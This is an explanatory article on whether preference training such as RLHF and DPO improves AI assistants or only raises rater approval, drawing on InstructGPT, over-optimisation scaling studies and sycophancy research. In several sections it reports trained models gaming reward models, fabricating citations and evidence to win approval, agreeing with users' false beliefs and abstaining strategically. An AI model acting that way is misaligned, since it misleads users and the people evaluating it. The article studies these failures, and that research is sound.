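# Does Preference Training Make AI Assistants Better, or Only Better at Pleasing Raters?

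## How preference training works, and what would count as real improvement

Preference training is a stage of building an AI assistant in which developers adjust a language model using judgments about which answers are better. The judgments may come from paid workers who compare answers, users who vote, or other AI models that stand in for people. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 have all gone through preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method appeals to developers because many qualities they want in an answer are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers.

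A rater's choice records which answer looked better to one person in the time available. Training on these choices improves the assistant when the answer that looked better was also better, but otherwise it teaches the model to give answers that only look better. How often each happens varies by task.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, and later work largely follows the same steps.

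The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. An SFT model already behaves like an assistant. But good examples are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. So the contractors next ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

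Rankings cover only the answers that someone has read. To score new ones, developers train a reward model: a second language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

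Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices raters made.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so the scale has no built-in threshold for an acceptable answer, and one false answer can score well above another. The scores track the raters' choices about as well as could be hoped. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. Reward models matched 72 per cent of the choices made by contractors they had learned from, and 70 per cent of those made by other contractors.

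Developers then train the SFT model to write answers that score well. With the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads the answers at this point. The quantity that PPO maximises is:

average reward score − β × (KL divergence from the SFT model)

KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and without a penalty the model may end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

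In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). If one answer scores higher than another by β, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7. A lead of 3β multiplies them by about 20. The penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting point, but it does not distinguish whether an answer scored well because it was right or because it sounded right.

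Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to remove the separate reward model. They rearranged the equation so that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. That shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so their algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), can train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with the largest corrections where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

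*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in practice, PPO uses fresh answers from the model in training, while DPO uses a fixed set collected beforehand. DPO takes less computation, but PPO can explore more. Both train the model to match the recorded preferences, so neither corrects the raters' errors.

### Quality, approval and reward score

Suppose a user asks whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets. The assistant answers confidently and cites a journal article that does not exist, giving authors and a year.

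This answer's ground-truth quality is poor because its evidence is invented. Its approval is high because a rater who has a few minutes and doesn't look the article up may well prefer it to a plainer answer that admits doubt. The reward model doesn't check the article either. If answers with precise references tended to win in its training data, it gives this one a high score, and PPO then makes such answers more common. A rater who searched for the article would have pushed training toward making them less common.

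Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed something close to this example. After RLHF, their models sometimes defended wrong answers with fabricated evidence. They label the three quantities R* (correctness), R-human (people's ratings) and R-train (the reward used in training). They point out that raters overlook subtle errors, so the training reward, which imitates their ratings, doesn't penalize those errors either.

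The researchers measured these gaps in their programming task. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. Human evaluators had ten minutes per program, and in a pilot study they wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers defined the training reward as passing the two simplest tests in the set. Evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another, at 0.59 with this reward, and at only 0.49 with actual correctness, which means that passing two easy tests predicted approval better than correctness did.

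An assistant can therefore go wrong in two ways, which need different remedies. First, the reward model may copy the raters badly and give high scores to text that any person would reject. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described this problem in a comment reproduced in Willison (2024), where he called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said that a model soon learns to game it if RLHF runs too long. More comparisons, a larger reward model or a stronger KL penalty can help, and people who see the bad output can reject it. Second, the raters themselves may be wrong. Even a reward model that copies them perfectly will then repeat their mistakes, and human evaluation of the finished model will not reveal the problem, because the evaluators share the weakness that training exploited.

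### What a fair comparison requires

To measure what preference training adds, a study has to compare the trained model with the SFT model it started from. A comparison with the base model also credits preference training with the gains from SFT. That error can be large, as it would be with the scores Ivison and colleagues report for each stage of one 13-billion-parameter model. On safety tests, the base model scored 32.7, the SFT model 91.8, and their best DPO model overall 91.9. Preference training therefore supplied only 0.1 points of the 59-point gain over the base model. On truthfulness, the same three models scored 32.7, 56.6 and 69.3, so preference training contributed more, though still less than SFT.

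A stricter version of this test would also give the SFT model extra training, to make sure that the gain comes from the kind of training and not the amount. NVIDIA ran this check in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one of its open models, by comparing reinforcement learning with an SFT model trained until it stopped improving. The reward came from automatic checks of the answers, not from preferences, but the design would work equally well for preferences.

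The score must also come from somewhere other than the raters or the reward model used in training. Otherwise the study only measures whether training reached its own target, which it usually does. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) openly uses such a set-up. A large reward model simulates human choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the experimenters both train and test their models on those simulated choices. This is a reasonable way to compare how efficiently algorithms learn preferences, but it cannot show that the preferred answers are true.

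New raters can reveal whether a model has merely learned the habits of particular people, but a new rater with the same few minutes will miss the same invented article. Checking whether a response is correct requires an answer key, a full test suite, a later outcome or experts without a time limit, and Wen and colleagues note that such experts are too expensive to use at scale. Many requests have no answer key. In the sample of customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues analysed, classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Evidence scored against known answers therefore bears most directly on a minority of those customers' requests.

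Finally, the answers should be of similar length. Raters are more likely to approve a flawed answer when it is wordy, so a model may win more comparisons simply by writing more. Researchers can compare answers of similar length, adjust for length statistically, or penalise it during training. Controlling for length matters most when a person or an AI model judges the whole answer, since extra paragraphs don't raise a score based on an answer key.

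Whether longer answers count as an improvement can depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained against rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. On research questions, the AI model DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. Yet at most 1 per cent of those answers passed a check for redundancy, against 35 to 42 per cent of the untrained model's. The trained model's answers did cover more of the required points, which outweighed the extra length in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rankings but not in those of a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna.

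### Why published comparisons rarely meet these conditions

Developers write technical reports mainly to show how a finished model compares with its rivals and predecessors. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) from Google DeepMind is typical. In blind votes on Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous answers, Gemma 4 31B was rated 1451 and the earlier Gemma 3 27B was rated 1366. By the standard rating formula, users would prefer the newer model about 62 per cent of the time. But the two models differ in architecture and size, and the newer one can write out its reasoning before it answers, so the votes measure approval of each model as a whole. The report also includes many benchmarks with known answers, which do measure quality, but again for finished models and not for the SFT stage alone.

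Even when a study uses an SFT baseline, raters' preferences may have influenced that baseline. Ouyang and colleagues emphasize their comparison with GPT-3, but they also tested SFT models, and they chose the final version of each by its reward-model score. NVIDIA's engineers built the conversational part of the SFT data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) by sampling several answers from another company's model and keeping the one that a reward model rated highest. An SFT model made in either way already partly reflects what raters like, so comparing it with the model after preference training understates the total effect of raters' preferences, good or bad.

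Leaderboard votes are also used in training. The reward model behind Nemotron 3 Nano was trained partly on a collection of Arena votes. For a model trained this way, a high Arena score would be weak independent evidence of quality, because the votes are the same kind of data as its training signal.

### Human preferences as one signal among several

Another difficulty is that current assistants seldom learn from human preferences alone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known solution, and from training on rubrics, where an AI judge scores each criterion. Developers may also add rewards for style or length. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists several of these sources of reward: reward models trained on human feedback, feedback from running code, and ground-truth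 rewards for solving mathematics problems.

Nemotron 3 Nano describes such a mixture more fully. Its developers began with SFT on more than 18 million samples, many of them written by other AI models. They then ran a round of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, followed by RLHF and a second round on verifiable rewards. The "verifiable" rounds covered mathematics, programming problems with unit tests, multiple-choice science questions and simulated office tasks. They also covered long documents and subtle instructions, but there an AI judge checked the responses.

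To bring human preferences into the RLHF stage, the developers trained another large language model on human comparisons, Arena votes and synthetic safety data. This model reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, rates each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair. The final reward combined these ratings with an adjustment favouring shorter answers and a bonus for short, high-quality answers.

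Automatic checks also have gaps. One task in the same mixture asks for a summary in a prescribed data format. The model earns the reward if the format is exactly right, and the developers state that, for simplicity, they don't reward the content. This reward doesn't depend on a rater's impression, but it doesn't measure whether the summary is good either.

The stages can also interfere with one another. In its account of RLHF, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) mentions a drop in performance so large that the gains from the earlier verifiable-reward stage could not be fully regained. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the stages have largely merged. One round of reinforcement learning covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and the model then learns from more than ten specialised teacher models in two cycles. No version of that model exists from just before or just after preference training, so nobody can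 isolate the effect of that training by comparing the two.

Separate training runs from a common starting point can restore the comparison. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) observes that most published recipes show what a mixture of datasets adds, but not the contribution of each one. The researchers trained a separate copy of the same model on each of five datasets, then tested each copy against the original on the same tasks with the same settings. The datasets contained expert-built tasks rather than raters' preferences. The closest counterparts for preferences are experiments like those of Ivison and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues, which used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, compared with 120 billion for Nemotron 3.5 Super.

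## Theory: when optimising for approval also raises quality

Even without a clean experiment, the mathematics of preference training shows when a higher reward brings higher quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition to explain why assistants often agree more with users' mistakes after RLHF. The formula holds for any property of an answer that has a bounded score, including correctness.

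### The covariance result

Recall that ideal KL-penalised training reweights the starting model's answers in proportion to exp(r/β), and call this factor an answer's weight. Let g be the property of interest, for instance 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. After training, the average of g equals the average of g times weight over the starting model's answers, divided by their average weight, Z. Subtracting the original average of g leaves:

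change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the property tend to carry larger weights. Since Z is always positive, the covariance alone decides whether the property becomes more or less common. Everything on the right-hand side describes the starting model's own answers to one prompt. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the quantity used here, so in their paper a larger β means stronger training.)

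For a yes-or-no property such as correctness, the formula becomes a comparison of two groups:

change in the share correct = p(1 − p) × (W_right − W_wrong) / Z

Here p is the share of correct answers before training, and W_right and W_wrong are the average weights of right and wrong answers. Training raises the share of correct answers exactly when W_right is greater than W_wrong.

The factor p(1 − p) limits how much training can change the model's accuracy. It is largest when the model answers a question correctly half the time, and zero when it always or never does. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on a test because it always answers six questions in ten correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Ideal training would leave its score at 60 per cent whatever the raters approved, because such training can only shift probability between answers the model already gives.

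When the KL penalty is strong, the weights are almost a linear function of the reward, and the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. Comparing the average rewards of right and wrong answers is then enough to predict the direction of the change. When the penalty is weak, the answers with the highest rewards largely determine the average weights, so this comparison can give the wrong result.

### Three cases with the same rise in approval

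An invented example shows what the formula implies for approval and correctness. A starting model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 if the rater approves and 0 if not, and β is 1, so an approved answer has a weight of about 2.72 and any other answer a weight of 1. The three cases differ only in which answers the raters approve.

| Raters approve | Approval before and after | Correctness before and after |
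|---|---|---|
| 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong | 62% → 82% | 60% → 74% |
| 60% of right answers, 60% of wrong | 60% → 80% | 60% → 60% |
| 50% of right answers, 70% of wrong | 58% → 79% | 60% → 56% |

In the first case, right answers have an average weight of 0.9 × 2.72 + 0.1 = 2.55, wrong answers have an average weight of 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 = 1.34, and the overall average is 2.07. Correctness rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × (2.55 − 1.34) / 2.07, or 14 percentage points.

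Approval rises by about 20 points in all three cases, so a developer who tracked only approval would judge them almost equally successful. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know how often raters approve right answers and how often they approve wrong ones, which requires knowing which answers are right. Training helps even when raters are inaccurate, as long as they approve right answers more often than wrong ones, but a small difference improves correctness only slightly. If raters approved 95 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones, approval would go from 93 to 97 per cent, while correctness would rise by less than one point.

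Training harder, by shrinking the KL penalty towards zero, eventually leaves only approved answers, but correctness still approaches only 60 per cent in the second case and 52 in the third, compared with 87 in the first. The raters' errors therefore limit the benefit even when training helps.

Best-of-N has its own version of the result:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's original probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 16, this makes the top-scoring answers nearly 16 times as common and almost eliminates those in the middle. Unlike the formula for KL-penalised training, which describes an ideal limit, this one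 describes the actual procedure.

The proof assumes that no two answers tie, so it does not directly cover a reward that can only be 0 or 1. Breaking ties at random gives a similar result. In the first case, picking the higher-scoring of two answers would raise correctness from 60 to 77 per cent.

### How stronger training can reverse a gain

In all three cases, correctness moves in one direction however strongly the model is trained, because the reward has only two values. Real reward models give a range of scores, and the highest-scoring answers may differ from those just below them. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which a rare group of very high scores reverses the effect of training. A version with invented numbers shows how this could reduce correctness.

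Suppose again that 60 per cent of the starting answers are right, and that every right answer scores 1. Of the wrong answers, 99 per cent score 0, but the reward model overrates the other 1 per cent and gives them a score of 3. At β = 1, training raises correctness from 60 to 77 per cent. At β = 1/3, correctness falls to 27 per cent. The average reward still rises, from 0.6 before training to 0.9 at β = 1 and 2.4 at β = 1/3. Only one starting answer in 250 was overrated, but exponential weighting makes these answers dominate as β falls.

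Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) systematically measured this pattern, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

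The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score's gain followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly that gain erodes. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then successfully tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

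Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely improved on chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. The KL penalty kept the model from moving as far from its starting point, much as ending training early would have, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

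Random noise cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, then each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average, so the noise shrinks the gain but does not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the reward model scoring answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

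Gao and colleagues' experiment covers only one of the two ways an assistant can go wrong. It measures how badly a proxy copies its gold model, and assumes the gold model's scores are correct. They acknowledge that human labellers may choose options that only appear to match their intent, and that the experiment excludes this error. If the labellers favour wrong answers, as in the third case in the table, correctness can fall from the start while the gold score is still rising.

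### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO-type methods, even though they do not use a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. However, the paper measured quality by GPT-4's preference, so its results are evidence about another judge's approval, not about correctness.

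Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as a developer samples more answers under best-of-N, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They compare the harmful cases to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The more answers a developer samples, the more likely the winner is one that the reward model overrates. An inaccurate score does not always cause harm, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount on every answer still ranks them correctly.

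*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an almost immediate decline in accuracy, measured against known answers. As a model was trained by reinforcement learning on legal reasoning, its proxy reward rose steadily across three early checkpoints, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 44 to 33 per cent. Over the whole run, accuracy on 320 questions fell by 43 points, and the answers came to include more citations and legal phrasing. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so part of the loss may come from withheld answers rather than new errors. This is one small study of one reward, and accuracy could have improved before the first checkpoint.

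More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Under this rule, doubling the data justifies adding only about 0.7 to the permitted divergence.

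They tested the data part of this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

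The same growth pattern persisted in a second version of the experiment, where random noise changed about a third of the labels. This fits the argument that independent noise slows improvement without reversing it. Aouad and colleagues did not test systematic errors, such as a consistent preference for confident mistakes, and they leave human preferences to future work.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, brought in real people's judgments. They used collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and asked how much the average human rating would rise if one shifted probability towards items with high proxy scores. For small shifts, the gain is approximately:

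A × √K + B × K

A depends on the covariance between the proxy and the human rating. B corrects for how that relationship changes as high-scoring items make up more of the total. Two proxies with the same average correlation can therefore produce different gains. The researchers estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. At the largest shift they checked, a KL divergence of 0.10, including B cut the prediction error by 8 to 44 per cent, depending on the dataset. That shift is only about half of what best-of-2 usually produces, so the formula describes light optimisation and cannot locate a peak in human ratings under stronger optimisation.

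### Sycophancy in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory using agreement with users' false beliefs. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

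The reward models favoured correcting the user's mistake on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40 per cent they gave a higher average score to responses that agreed with it. An overall average would hide this difference between prompts. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

The researchers next checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether agreeing with the user's error had scored higher, then applied best-of-N to a different SFT model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Training that SFT model with PPO also made it more sycophantic overall.

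The instructions that produced the two kinds of response may also have changed their tone and length, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for either. Some of the measured preference for agreement could be a preference for an encouraging style. This objection applies less to the best-of-N test, because the SFT model wrote its answers without those instructions.

Raters who lean towards agreement can produce a reward that favours it, but how often they prefer agreement does not determine whether its average reward is higher. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one. A few lopsided defeats can therefore outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat the corrections 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth wins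 only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons, yet the average reward slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts β × log(W_agree / W_correct) from the reward of every agreeing answer on prompts where this amount is positive. The same calculation works for correctness. In the third case in the table, taking 0.17 off the reward of each wrong answer would hold correctness at 60 per cent. But a developer would need to identify the wrong answers during training, which the raters failed to do. Detecting agreement is easier than detecting error, though a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction.

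### What the idealised theory leaves out

The covariance formula for KL-penalised training assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but in practice it can fall short. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 968 preference pairs, and it achieved about half the ideal gain at the same KL divergence (0.021 against 0.042, as scored by a separate reward model that stood in for human judgment). They estimated this by reweighting a fixed set of answers rather than generating new ones, so it is a rough guide to what full-scale training would achieve.

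In explaining how raters' preferences enter the reward, Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to learn any pattern of scores. A reward model trained on real data adds its own errors, which may strengthen the raters' bias or partly cancel it.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A confident tone that earns approval on easy questions, where confident answers are usually right, could carry over to hard questions, where they are not. The covariance for a hard question would not predict that change.

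Finally, the covariance is hard to estimate when rare answers matter most. In the example where correctness fell to 27 per cent, overrated answers made up one in 250 of the starting model's outputs. A developer who inspected 100 answers before training would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no overrated ones.

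## What developers found when they compared models before and after

Developers can also test the question by comparing a model's answers before and after preference training. In the best-known study, InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI tested GPT-3, supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models and InstructGPT in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and published scores for each stage. The models are several generations old, but the study still shows which stage of training produced which change.

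### How much more raters liked InstructGPT

In the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose requests had not gone into the training data. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was easy to beat because it often continued a prompt instead of carrying it out. When asked to turn a recipe into a shopping list, it wrote the next cooking step. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-3 with a prefix that showed it how to follow instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and they used the one with the highest reward-model score. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. They even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3.

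These figures include any gains from SFT as well as those from preference training. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the 175B SFT model 73 per cent of the time, so preference training itself raised approval a good deal.

Some of the differences between the SFT model and InstructGPT could come from their supervised fine-tuning rather than from PPO. The SFT model in the tests had gone through the contractors' example answers 16 times. InstructGPT was made by applying PPO to a different SFT model, which had gone through them twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

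The contractors' instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first while producing the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT therefore achieved its high win rate under a different standard from the one used to produce its training data, though the contractors were still judging truthfulness from what they read and knew.

### Truthfulness depends on the measure

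One of the study's two measures of truthfulness was how often a model made up information in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text. Contractors marked the answers that added anything else. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT did so in 21 per cent of its answers and GPT-3 in 41 per cent.

The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), came with a table that also included the SFT models:

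| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

OpenAI describes the results in its table as combined across model sizes, although the toxicity scores match the paper's scores for the 175B models alone. The table also shows a slightly lower rate of made-up content for InstructGPT than the paper does. That difference is much smaller than the gap between the training stages. In the table, SFT cut made-up content by about four fifths, but InstructGPT produced more than twice as much of it as the SFT models.

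The shopping list shows how this can happen. InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 by producing a list, but it added quantities that weren't in the recipe, such as eight zucchini and a pound of beef. A rater who puts helpfulness first may well prefer a list with quantities. Ouyang and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the different SFT setup may also have contributed.

The other measure, TruthfulQA, gives the opposite result. It consists of 817 short questions that invite a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Its designers selected some because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong. A model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", so researchers usually report the share of answers that are both true and informative. The SFT models did slightly worse than GPT-3, and scores rose above GPT-3's only after preference training.

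The size of that improvement is less clear. In the introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", which fits OpenAI's table. In the results section, they call the improvements "small but significant" and say that the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT still had an advantage on questions that weren't selected to be hard for GPT-3, though it was a couple of percentage points smaller.

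Those results come from human graders. Automatic grading showed a far larger effect at 175B, where the share of true and informative answers rose from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 69 per cent for InstructGPT. Two of the benchmark's creators pointed out that the automatic scores overstated the gains, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, the automatic graders judged 85 per cent of the 175B SFT model's answers true, against 61 per cent of InstructGPT's. But they judged only 21 per cent of the SFT model's answers both true and informative, against 32 per cent of InstructGPT's. The SFT model declined to answer most of the time, so which model did better depends on how much credit a non-answer gets.

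### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 sentence openings. They sampled 5,000, deliberately including many toxic ones, and asked the models to complete them. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the completions. Contractors also rated the 175B models' completions of 1,729 openings.

InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be polite and respectful. Without that instruction, the two models had nearly the same automatic toxicity scores at 175B, 0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3. When the researchers asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT was more toxic, scoring 0.400 against GPT-3's 0.285. Human ratings agreed with the automatic scores in the first two conditions. These results look more like better instruction-following than a general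 reduction in toxicity.

Human raters judged the SFT model the least toxic, but they also liked its completions least and found them the least plausible as continuations. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate text. The SFT model's automatic toxicity scores were almost the same as InstructGPT's when both were instructed to be respectful, so SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement over GPT-3 on this measure.

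The study found no overall reduction in bias. The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as a mechanic who is "he" in one and "she" in the other, and measured how evenly a model divided its probability between them. A score of 1 means no preference. On one test, Winogender, the 175B version of GPT-3 scored 0.735 and the 175B version of InstructGPT scored 0.737. When the models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT fell to 0.696 while GPT-3 rose to 0.796, which counts as more bias in InstructGPT. However, the score treats any strong preference as bias, whether or not it follows a stereotype, and the researchers think the instructed models may simply have become more certain of their choices.

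### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of other abilities when they train a model to behave as people want. InstructGPT showed such a loss. The table below gives scores for the 175B models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
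| DROP (reasoning about a passage, often with numbers) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The PPO column shows the results of plain preference training. To produce the version they call InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues alternated between training the model to raise its reward and training it to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. This recovered much of the lost performance without noticeably reducing approval. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. On the 1.3B model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not restore the scores on the two reading tests. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts don't use.

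Preference training caused only part of the losses. Without worked examples in the prompt, almost the entire loss on DROP was already present in the SFT model. When the prompt included examples, the SFT model matched GPT-3 on DROP (35.9 against 35.3), and plain PPO lowered the score to 27.8. The scoring may also exaggerate the losses. SQuADv2 and DROP are scored by word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence scores lower than the same answer in two words.

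OpenAI argues that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2 per cent of the computation and data that went into GPT-3. That fits the theoretical result that ideal preference training only redistributes probability among answers the starting model can already give.

### What new raters can rule out

OpenAI hired a second group of contractors to check whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the original 40. The new group came from the same suppliers but had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors.

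The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of preferences among contractors whose ratings they were trained on, and 69.6 per cent in the fifth group. Because the drop was small, contractors' personal quirks explain little of what the reward models learned.

Neither test can detect a weakness that most raters share, such as a tendency to overlook invented details. The second group of contractors agreed with one another more often than the first (77 per cent of the time against 73), but raters can agree with one another and still make the same mistake.

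Ouyang and colleagues describe a probable example, in which InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. One question asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed, but InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several factors. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model may have learned to reward humble wording wherever it appeared, and any contractors following the same instructions could have introduced the same fault.

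The raters also had to guess what the customers wanted, because they had not written the prompts and did not know where the answers would be used.

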